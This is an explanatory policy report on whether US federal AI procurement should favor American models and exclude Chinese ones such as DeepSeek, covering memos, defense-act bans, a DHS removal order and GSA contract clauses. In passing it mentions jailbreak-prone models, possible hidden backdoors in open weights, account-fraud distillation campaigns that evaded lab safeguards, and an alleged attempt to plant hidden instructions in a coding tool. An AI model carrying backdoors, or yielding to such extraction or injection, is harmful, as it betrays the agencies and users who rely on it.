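# Should US government AI procurement favor American models and exclude Chinese ones?

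## What federal and state rules now require

AI procurement is the purchase of AI models and software built on them by government agencies. The US federal government has two separate policies on where that AI should come from. The first is a preference for American AI, which the White House has told agencies to buy since April 2025. The second is a series of bans, nearly all aimed at DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, whose cheap reasoning model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Congress barred DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems in December 2025, and in July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove them. Several states have their own bans. No law or government-wide order yet bars all Chinese AI.

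In this report, a Chinese model is one that a company in China first trained, wherever it runs afterward. Where it runs matters a lot for security. With a hosted service, such as DeepSeek's China-hosted phone app, the developer runs the model on its own servers and receives whatever users type. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download and run it. A locally run model runs on computers that the agency or a US company controls, with no connection to the developer. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights as well as hosting them, so an American cloud company can serve the same model from a data center in Virginia without DeepSeek receiving an official's questions.

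A domestic preference and a ban also have different effects. A preference favors American suppliers but leaves others eligible, so a French or Korean company can lose a sale even when nobody has security concerns about it. A ban excludes a particular supplier without helping American firms compete against the rest. The strictest kind, an exclusion and removal order, also requires agencies to remove any banned products they have already installed.

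### The preference for American AI

The federal preference for American AI comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending. On April 3, 2025, its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which declares it US policy "to buy American" and to maximize the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States," as far as the law allows.

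M-25-22 does not define American-made AI, and it sets no price advantage for American bids, no minimum share of American work and no penalty. Many real products are therefore hard to classify. An American company might train a model in a Norwegian data center, or a French company might train one in Texas. An American startup might take Chinese weights, fine-tune them (train them further on its own data) in California and sell the result. Each of these products is partly "developed and produced" in the United States, but a contracting officer has no test for deciding whether that is enough. The memo also does not mention China, so it alone would not stop an agency from buying a Chinese model. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's shared purchasing, has drafted a clause that would write the preference for American AI into contracts.

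Most of M-25-22 concerns the terms agencies should get from any AI vendor, and here the requirements are much more specific. Vought's main worry was vendor lock-in, meaning dependence on one supplier because switching costs too much. Contracts must include protections against it, which can include:

- transfer of the vendor's knowledge to the agency,
- portability, so that the agency can move its data and models elsewhere,
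- rights to code and models that the vendor produces under the contract,
- openness about licensing and prices.

A footnote lists open-source licenses, including licenses for AI models, among the vendor practices that agencies may reward when they compare bids. Contracts must permanently forbid vendors to train publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public inputs, or on the outputs, unless the agency explicitly agrees. Vendors may collect and keep agency data only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it. Agencies must also be able to test the system regularly on data they choose, which the vendor should not have access to.

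These terms apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memo. They also apply when an agency renews or extends an older contract after that date. M-25-22 does not cover the intelligence agencies or AI that forms part of a national security system. It also exempts common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that suggests text, and most AI that agencies acquire for research. Another exemption covers AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally while working for the government. The memo therefore does not apply to a consultant who drafts a report with a Chinese model that the agency did not request, although Vought told agencies to consider whether some solicitations should require vendors to disclose such use.

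### Agency and state bans in early 2025

Agencies began banning Chinese models one at a time, before the preference for American models began. In late January 2025, as DeepSeek's app climbed the download charts, the Navy told its personnel not to use it, citing security and ethical concerns about the model's origin. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, blocked the DeepSeek website the same week. The Commerce Department also banned DeepSeek on government devices, according to KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters report from October 2026. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) describes agencies in this period as using their own discretion. This discretion matters legally because an agency head could impose a ban quickly and lift it just as fast, and other agencies did not have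 to follow.

States moved at about the same speed. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the executive branch took the lead in Texas, New York and Virginia, while lawmakers in Georgia and Kansas introduced bills covering DeepSeek and other Chinese models on state devices. Virginia's order, dated February 11, 2025, bars state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state devices. It also bars state contractors from using it on equipment that the state owns or leases, and bars everyone from using it over state-run wireless networks.

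The governor's reasons concerned both DeepSeek's service and the model itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed executive order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI* lists possible Chinese government access to user data and the app's unencrypted data transmission, both of which depend on using DeepSeek's own service. It also lists the ease of "jailbreaking" the model (tricking it into ignoring its safety training) and its failure to block harmful prompts, weaknesses that can remain whatever computer runs the model.

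Reuters also names Tennessee, which makes at least four states with bans in force. The number is probably higher, since Reuters gave New York, Tennessee and Virginia only as examples.

### The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

Congress first legislated on DeepSeek in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy bill, which became law in December 2025. Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to exclude and remove "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the definition, which covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, including successors. It also covers any AI from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, and from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least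 20 percent.

The definition depends on who developed the AI, so the ban covers a copy of DeepSeek's weights on a Pentagon server with no outside network connection as well as the phone app. Contractors also may not use covered AI in performing a Pentagon contract. The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, for testing and evaluation needed for national security, for counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other operational military work, and for mission-critical functions. Any waiver requires taking whatever steps the Secretary thinks necessary to reduce the risk.

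Section 1532 is much weaker for every other Chinese developer. The Secretary "shall consider" guidance excluding AI from a wider group of companies if the Secretary finds that the AI poses a national security risk, but can meet that duty without issuing any guidance. The group includes AI companies that are domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, companies that those countries control without adequate safeguards, and companies on the government's trade screening list or the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If the Secretary issues the guidance, the contractor ban extends to the AI it names.

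The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 1532 as a prohibition on AI from all four countries, which is broader than the statute. By contrast, Kraus's *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026) correctly distinguishes the mandatory parts from the discretionary ones.

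The difference matters for a company like Alibaba, which makes the Qwen family of open-weight models. In July 2026, the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) told contracting officers not to treat Alibaba as a "Chinese military company" as defined in the department's rules on prohibited sources. The Secretary could still apply section 1532 to Qwen, since being domiciled in China is enough for a company to qualify, but that would take a new decision.

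Section 6604 of the same act requires the Director of National Intelligence to write guidelines requiring intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems. Kraus reads this ban as narrower than the Pentagon's in section 1532, because it covers DeepSeek's application rather than all of the company's models.

### The DHS order against DeepSeek

Most federal employees work for civilian agencies, which neither section covers. DHS closed that gap with the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The law grew out of an earlier case, as Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains: in 2017 DHS had barred agencies from using products of Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus maker, and Congress then created a standing procedure for such decisions. It works like this:

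1. Someone inside or outside the government refers a supplier, product or service to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a panel drawn from several agencies.
2. The council reviews public and non-public information about the security risk.
3. If it finds the risk unacceptable, the council recommends exclusion (no new purchases), removal (replacing what agencies already have) or both. The supplier gets notice and 30 days to argue back.
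4. The recommendation goes to three officials, each with power over a different part of the government. The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defense systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems.
5. Contractors must then comply too. A standard contract clause forbids them to supply or use the banned product in performing a contract that the order covers, and makes them check the government's contractor website, SAM.gov, for orders, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*.

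Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) notes that a supplier has few ways to fight an order under the act once an official has signed it. The procedure went unused for years until September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence issued the first order, against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company.

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin's order against DeepSeek carries the date July 24, 2026, but the public learned of it only in October. DHS published it in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of official notices, on October 20. (Johnson gives June 26 as the date of Mullin's letter. Other accounts point to July, among them EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026), which takes July 24 from the order's cover.)

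Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the fullest description of the order. Civilian agencies must immediately stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove their products from approved-product lists and government online marketplaces. They must also remove any of these products they already have. The purchasing ban and the removal requirement both extend to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations," which could cover a good deal of American software, depending on how the phrase is interpreted. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek for their own purposes, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). A company with a civilian agency contract may use it only outside its contract work.

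Mullin gave several reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government's cyber and intelligence services access to private companies' infrastructure. Users give DeepSeek personal information when they open an account, and the service may also track their devices. The Chinese government could obtain prompts from federal employees or vendors, which could "produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs." Outside security researchers had found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Mullin also wrote that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities."

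Only the last of these reasons applies when an agency runs the model on its own machines, because the others concern DeepSeek's servers, accounts or app. The order still covers locally run copies. The published case for covering them is a single sentence, qualified by "may", though the council also had evidence that DHS has not published. Johnson adds that the privacy concerns about data collection could apply to American models too.

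An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance. It needs a "compelling justification," such as harm to a mission-critical function or a national interest, and should describe any other measures to reduce the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that defends civilian networks, approves or rejects each request. DHS did not explain how to count the 60 days. The deadline was September 22, four weeks before publication, if the count starts on July 24, or December 19 if it starts at publication. The earlier date fits the wording better, and it would mean that a vendor who first heard of the order in October was already too late to ask its agency customer to apply. Until removal is complete, DHS only encourages agencies to monitor their network traffic, keep more detailed logs and flag unusual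 activity.

The order does not cover national security systems or the systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence, which other officials oversee. DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer it covers. It omits Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, although Johnson reports that security officials worry about Chinese open-weight models more generally. A civilian agency that removed DeepSeek in August could have replaced it with Alibaba's Qwen without breaking the order. By the time DHS published the order, three federal agencies had accused DeepSeek in a joint advisory of copying American models by training on their outputs, but Mullin did not rely on that accusation.

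### The bills in Congress

The No Adversarial AI Act would replace this company-by-company approach with a rule based on country. A bipartisan group introduced it in both chambers in June 2025. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, leads the House bill, with Raja Krishnamoorthi, Darin LaHood and Ritchie Torres as co-sponsors, according to WMAL's *Lawmakers Aim to Wall Off Chinese AI from U.S. Government Agencies*. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the Senate version.

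The bill would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which also handles FASCSA referrals, would publish a list of banned models and update it every 180 days, according to EcomCrew's *Bipartisan Bill Would Permanently Bar Chinese AI From U.S. Federal Agencies*. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* mentions exceptions for research and counterterrorism. The bill would make a model's origin enough to ban it, whereas under current law someone has to make the security case against each new Chinese lab. DeepSeek's app had been famous for about 18 months before DHS issued its order. The bill had not passed when DHS announced that order. In Select Committee on the CCP's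 *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), Moolenaar praised the order and described what his act would do "if passed."

The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act is older and much narrower. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and LaHood introduced it in the House in February 2025, modeling it on the earlier TikTok ban. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the Senate counterpart, S. 765, would give OMB 60 days to write standards requiring agencies to remove the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer or a company that High Flyer owns. The bill has not become law either, and the defense act and the DHS order now cover most of the same ground. A statute would still be more durable, because a later Homeland Security secretary could rescind Mullin's order without asking Congress.

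Kraus observes that most significant federal lawmaking on AI happens through the annual defense bill, which makes the fiscal 2027 version the likeliest vehicle for either proposal. That bill was not yet law in early December 2026, so for now it adds nothing to what agencies must do. These are the main rules in force:

| Rule | Who must comply | What it bars | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memo M-25-22 (new contracts from September 30, 2025) | Federal agencies other than intelligence agencies | Nothing; it sets a preference for American AI | National security systems, most research, common commercial software, contractors' incidental use |
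| Fiscal 2026 defense act, section 1532 | Defense Department and its contractors | All AI from DeepSeek, High Flyer and High Flyer's affiliates | Case-by-case waivers for research, testing, military operations and mission-critical work |
| Fiscal 2026 defense act, section 6604 | Intelligence agencies | DeepSeek's application and successors | A matter for the Director of National Intelligence's guidelines |
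| DHS order of July 24, 2026 | Civilian agencies, and contractors in their work for them | DeepSeek products and third-party products built with them | Written request within 60 days, for CISA to decide |
| State bans (at least Texas, New York, Virginia and Tennessee) | State agencies; in Virginia also contractors on state equipment | DeepSeek on state devices, and in Virginia on state networks | Vary by state |

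## The case for American models and against Chinese ones

Much of the official case against Chinese AI goes back to one congressional investigation. On April 16, 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which Moolenaar chairs, published *DeepSeek Unmasked*. The committee alleged that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, censors its answers to suit the CCP, copied American models and runs on restricted American chips. It recommended banning federal purchases of any Chinese model and their use on government devices. Bot Mutiny notes that DHS cited a House select committee report in the footnotes to its DeepSeek order.

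Supporters of these bans have different goals, which justify different rules. Those who want to prevent leaks of government data can accept a Chinese model that runs on an agency's own servers, but those who want federal money to build up American AI companies have no reason to make that exception.

### Chinese law and government data

A company in China cannot safely refuse its government. The committee wrote that Chinese cybersecurity and intelligence laws compel companies to share data with the state, and DeepSeek acknowledges in its privacy policy that user data goes to China. That data includes chat histories, device details and the way a person types. A federal employee's chat history could contain a draft sanctions list or the details of a taxpayer's dispute. Even if DeepSeek wanted to protect its American users, it would still have to comply with a government demand for their data.

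The committee also alleged a more direct link to the Chinese state. Feroot Security, a cybersecurity company, had found code in DeepSeek's web login page that connected to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. In its summary, the committee says this channel "funnels" Americans' data to China, but it later concedes that the extent of the transmission "remains unconfirmed." Byron Tau of the Associated Press reported in February 2025 that researchers had seen no data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, but could not rule it out for other users.

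DeepSeek's best-known answer on privacy did not address the risk. It told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in the country and that European law did not apply to it.

The argument against the hosted service is strong even without the China Mobile link, because DeepSeek admits where the data goes and the laws are public. The committee did not document a case of Beijing demanding the data, but Americans probably wouldn't hear of one. The argument does not apply to locally run models.

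### Pressure on suppliers

A second worry is that Beijing could make a supplier change its product once agencies depend on it. In a letter to the White House science office on March 13, 2025, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecom equipment maker, and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm (Lehane, 2025). He saw the greatest danger in critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses.

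Lehane also called DeepSeek "state-controlled," which goes beyond the evidence. The committee traced control of the company to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, though it also pointed to state subsidies and other ties. DHS describes DeepSeek as privately owned. But the argument doesn't depend on state ownership, because Chinese law binds private companies too.

How much this matters depends on where the model runs. The operator of a hosted service can replace the model without telling anyone. Weights on an agency's own disk stay the same until the agency installs a new version, so the developer would have to plant any harmful behavior before publishing them. Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, thinks that risk is enough to justify a ban. He wrote to the Commerce Secretary in July 2026 that open-weight Chinese models may contain backdoors (hidden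 behaviors that appear only when a certain input is present) and that auditing gives limited assurance (Cotton, 2026).

The select committee cited censorship as its evidence of state influence. It reported that DeepSeek's chatbot alters or suppresses answers on politically sensitive topics in 85 percent of cases, a figure from Promptfoo, a company that tests AI models. The press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), said instead that this happens in more than 85 percent of all DeepSeek's responses. That is plainly wrong, since most people's questions have nothing to do with Taiwan or Tiananmen Square.

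The committee described two layers of censorship. A filter in the hosted service erases some answers before users see them, and training biases the model itself. Only the bias from training comes with the downloaded weights. That bias would matter a good deal to a State Department analyst summarizing news about Taiwan, but probably very little to someone sorting invoices.

Moolenaar extended the argument in a January letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), asking the Commerce Department for rules on the use of Chinese models in American industries. He cited a security company's tests of DeepSeek's code and Chinese procurement records that show military hospitals and defense mobilization units using DeepSeek. The procurement records are weaker evidence than they seem, because anyone, including an army, can download the weights without an arrangement with the company.

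### Accusations of copying

Some supporters object to rewarding companies that they accuse of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is a routine technique. Toner (2026), who leads a Georgetown University research center and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model, which the American labs' terms of service forbid.

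The select committee found it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had done this, mostly on the word of American AI companies. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used the models to grade and filter training data. It also said it saw its models' phrasing in DeepSeek's R1. The committee did not publish the underlying records, and OpenAI competes with DeepSeek. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers denied that the model had learned from reasoning examples copied from OpenAI, but acknowledged that web pages in its base model's training data contained text that OpenAI's models had written.

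American labs published more evidence in 2026. On February 12, OpenAI told the committee that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, according to NDTV. On February 23, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic said it had traced some of the accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of the exchanges, or roughly 1 percent, and MiniMax for more than 13 million. Federal rules ban DeepSeek by name but not MiniMax, so the bans do not match the scale of the alleged copying.

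The government then made the accusation itself. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes its company-by-company claims:

- DeepSeek had run organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024.
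- Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT for its Kimi models, starting in mid-2025.
- Alibaba had distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen.
- MiniMax had extracted reasoning and training data, and had tried to slip hidden instructions into Anthropic's coding tool.
- StepFun had taken reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026.
- Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

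The agencies also wrote that DeepSeek's famous $5.6 million figure for training left out the cost of data it had obtained this way. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness," but not that Beijing ordered them. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, and a Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusations.

It is less certain how much the copying helped. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Toner had testified in April that the evidence of distillation was strong, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese labs keep up. Toner relied on public information, and the agencies presumably know more. Still, a count of queries does not measure how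 much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation.

It is also unclear how a purchasing ban would punish the copying. An agency that downloads free weights pays the developer nothing, though the developer may still gain users and prestige. The objection to spending public money therefore applies mainly to paid services. A government that consistently refused to buy from companies that copy others' work would also have to consider its American suppliers, since CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media companies are suing American AI labs for training on their work without permission.

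If the committee's allegation about chips is true, buying DeepSeek's models would also reward a company for breaking the rules. The committee relied on an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips. Half were H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a license until April 2025, so owning them does not show that DeepSeek broke the law. The estimated 10,000 H100s are harder to explain, because US export rules had covered that chip since 2022. The committee also pointed to a Singapore fraud case that media reports had linked to DeepSeek. Nvidia said it follows the government's export rules.

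### Federal demand and the American labs

The industrial argument is that the government should use its purchasing power to create demand for American AI. Cotton, who makes this argument most directly, wants to extend the DeepSeek ban to other Chinese models and bar contractors throughout the government from using them, partly because this would send "an unmistakable demand signal for American alternatives." He cites Cursor as one example, an American coding tool that large defense contractors use to write software for the Pentagon. Cursor's agent is based on Moonshot's Kimi, so under Cotton's proposal the company would have to change models or lose those customers.

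Cotton acknowledges that customers choose Chinese models because they are cheap, flexible and "good enough," and he wants the government to support American open models too. Without that support, the ban could push contractors toward expensive closed models. The select committee also presented its procurement ban partly as an answer to China's strategy of winning market share with low-cost open models.

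The American labs' requests are narrower than some critics suggest. In a 2025 letter, Lehane proposed a ban on equipment and models from China "that violate user privacy and create security risks," as a possible security requirement for data centers in "Tier I" countries. That tier would include American allies and other countries that commit to what OpenAI calls democratic AI. Internet Governance Project (2025) read this as a call to ban Chinese models in all those countries and criticized it as protectionism that repeated the campaigns against Huawei and TikTok. Neither Lehane's letter nor Anthropic's February 2026 post contains a request to ban federal purchases of Chinese models. Anthropic asked industry and government to coordinate against distillation, and argued that distillation strengthened the case for chip export controls.

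Lehane asked for changes to federal purchasing that would help OpenAI. He proposed faster security approval for AI tools, with criteria that could include incorporation in the United States and a "first-party AI model" ranked in the top 20 on a recognized evaluation. These criteria would favor companies that train their own leading models over startups that build on other companies' models.

The labs have a commercial interest in restrictions on their cheapest competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models in July 2026, and that closed labs stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of such models. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, has called this potential regulatory capture. OpenAI replied that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework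 for testing new models. In Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), a single unnamed source close to the administration said that leading labs or their allies brought it an idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. The labs' interest does not make their evidence false, but it is a good reason for the government to check it.

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) treats Chinese models mainly as something to test. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, evaluate them for CCP talking points and censorship. It also calls for assessments of the security risks, including backdoors, of using adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy. On procurement, it recommends contracting only with developers whose language models are objective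 and free from "top-down ideological bias," and it proposes a shared purchasing toolbox to help agencies choose among models. A strict reading of the bias rule could exclude a model with trained-in Chinese censorship. But the plan recommends neither a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models nor a price advantage or quota for American ones.

### Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok

Supporters can point to three earlier bans that Washington imposed without public proof of an attack on a federal system. In September 2017, DHS gave civilian agencies 90 days to begin removing Kaspersky's antivirus software. It cited the software's deep access to computers, company officials' ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian laws that could compel the company to help Russian intelligence. Newspapers soon reported that Russian hackers had used the software to find secret files on an NSA worker's home computer,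 though Kaspersky denied helping them. Congress added its own ban, and a federal appeals court upheld that ban in 2018 as a way to protect government systems.

The Kaspersky ban is a good precedent for acting on risk but a weaker one for banning model weights. Antivirus software reads the whole computer and constantly exchanges data with its maker, whereas a locally run model does neither.

The fiscal 2019 defense act barred agencies from buying equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer. It also barred them from contracting with companies that rely on such equipment, much as Cotton proposes for Chinese models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, liken the Pentagon's DeepSeek ban to the 2019 act. The public evidence against the two companies was thin. A 2012 House Intelligence Committee report criticized their evasive answers about their ties to Beijing but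 published no proof of spying. British officials who examined Huawei's code found serious flaws, which they blamed on poor engineering rather than Chinese interference.

The best lesson from Huawei and ZTE is that excluding them earlier would have been much cheaper. Removing their equipment from small American phone networks became a program of about $5 billion. This supports acting on Chinese AI before agencies depend on it. However, a model is far easier to replace than a cell tower, especially if the agency has kept its data and software portable.

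TikTok is the closest precedent for DeepSeek's app. Congress barred it from federal devices in December 2022, the same month that its Chinese owner, ByteDance, admitted that employees had improperly obtained journalists' data. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the American market, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld that law because of the data TikTok collects. DeepSeek's app also sends personal data to a company subject to Chinese law. The comparison doesn't extend to DeepSeek's model weights, because an agency can download and run them without DeepSeek but could not run TikTok without ByteDance.

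### Restrictions in allied countries

The select committee noted that "multiple countries" had restricted DeepSeek's app. Their measures differ a lot, and most of them concern personal data:

| Country | Measure | Who must comply | Does it cover the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Data protection authority's order of January 2025 to stop processing Italians' data | DeepSeek, for all users in Italy | No, only the hosted service |
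| Taiwan | Public-sector ban, early 2025 | Government agencies | Unclear; the stated concern was data leaving Taiwan |
| Australia | Security direction of February 2025 to remove DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" | Federal government bodies | Probably, since "products" is a broad term |
| South Korea | Blocks at several ministries, and a pause in new app downloads from February to April 2025 | Ministry staff; DeepSeek, for the downloads | No, only the hosted service |
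| Germany | Berlin data protection commissioner's request of June 2025 that Apple and Google consider blocking the app | Apple and Google, which make the decision | No, only the app |
| Czechia | Ban in state administration, July 2025 | State bodies | Not when the model runs locally, under conditions |

Australia's direction comes closest to the American bans. Czechia offers the clearest alternative, because the cybersecurity agency's warning behind its ban exempts DeepSeek's open models if their code is open to inspection and they run locally without contacting the company's servers. The Pentagon and DHS bans have no such exemption.

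## The case for fewer restrictions: cost, competition and open models

Some critics of these rules think agencies should buy on merit and tested security, and let a Chinese model that passes the tests compete on equal terms with American ones. Others accept a ban on Chinese hosted services and object mainly to a strict preference for American AI, which would also exclude French models and open-source software that volunteers in many countries maintain.

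The case for the merit view is that a test examines the product itself, whereas country of origin is only a clue to what might be wrong with it, and American models can have security flaws too. But this view relies on tests that can find a deliberately hidden backdoor, and Cotton doubts that such tests exist. The second view depends less on such tests, since few people suspect a French lab of sabotage. Trade groups for government vendors are closer to the second view, and they spent much of 2026 arguing with the General Services Administration (GSA) over one contract clause.

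### GSA's contract clause

GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies use to buy commercial products. On March 6, 2026, it proposed adding an AI clause to those contracts. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contractors to use "only American AI Systems" and prohibited any AI components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. GSA defined American AI as AI "developed and produced in the United States," a phrase from M-25-22, which set only a loose preference for American AI and didn't explain the phrase. The draft therefore left unclear which systems it would ban.

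Read literally, the draft would have excluded an American chatbot that relied on a German software library. *AI for Government* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that GSA also had not explained how an American-only rule would fit with the Trade Agreements Act, which obliges the United States to treat products from its trade partners reciprocally.

Three trade associations objected that spring:

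- TechNet's *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001, Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argued that M-25-22 tells agencies to maximize their use of American AI, which is much weaker than a prohibition. TechNet also warned that the ban could hit online marketplaces that offer agencies a choice of models, which help them avoid lock-in.
- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Response to Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) asked how ownership, foreign investment and the location of training data would affect a product's eligibility.
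- The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* predicted less competition and possibly higher costs. It added that European governments could cite the rule to defend their own data localization laws, which Washington wants them to loosen.

None of the three estimated the ban's cost, and all of them represent companies that sell to the government. But their complaint about the definition was right, because a contractor could not have known whether it was complying.

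They also proposed different replacements. TechNet would restrict AI that foreign adversary entities had "developed, controlled, hosted, or materially influenced," which would exclude a copy of Qwen on an agency's own server. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted risk tiers, with limits on sensitive uses of foreign AI and a waiver process. The Coalition for Government Procurement suggested looking at who controls the model and where it runs. That test might allow a Chinese model that an American company operates in Virginia, although the coalition did not say so.

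The vendors were less keen on competition through portability. GSA's draft would have turned M-25-22's concern about lock-in into binding terms by requiring open data formats and prohibiting proprietary technologies that "create vendor dependencies." The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called this part of the draft a de facto ban on modern commercial software, because nearly all large platforms have proprietary components. It was willing to guarantee at least one open or standard way to export data. That is a reasonable minimum, but agencies also need to keep their custom tools and workflows when they switch vendors, and incumbent vendors profit when agencies can't do so.

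GSA backed down on the American-only rule in June. In its revised draft, it told contractors to "maximize" their use of language models from companies that are incorporated in the US, subject to US law and free of foreign control, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source code and published research, if they created no security or foreign-control risk.

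The June draft created a new difficulty for open models. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explained that the draft's obligations had to reach everyone in a model's supply chain, including developers with no part in the government contract. A developer that posts weights online may not know that an agency is using them. Nvidia told GSA that this requirement would exclude open models from government contracting because their publishers could not meet the obligations, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Palantir, which builds software around other companies' models, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement asked in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) whether foreign contributions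 to an American-run open model would disqualify it.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, which lets an agency change its purchasing rules before completing formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory on October 19. GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is due to follow.

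The final clause covers purchases of AI but generally leaves out contractors' internal tools. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that contractors need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to suppliers of "fully open" models, whose developers publish their training data and code along with the weights. This exception does not extend to open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Qwen, because none of them comes with its full training data.

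This may matter less in practice, because the clause's requirements now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. They cover the cloud company that runs a model, but not a lab that publishes the weights and never sees officials' prompts. Nvidia had asked for roughly this, arguing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

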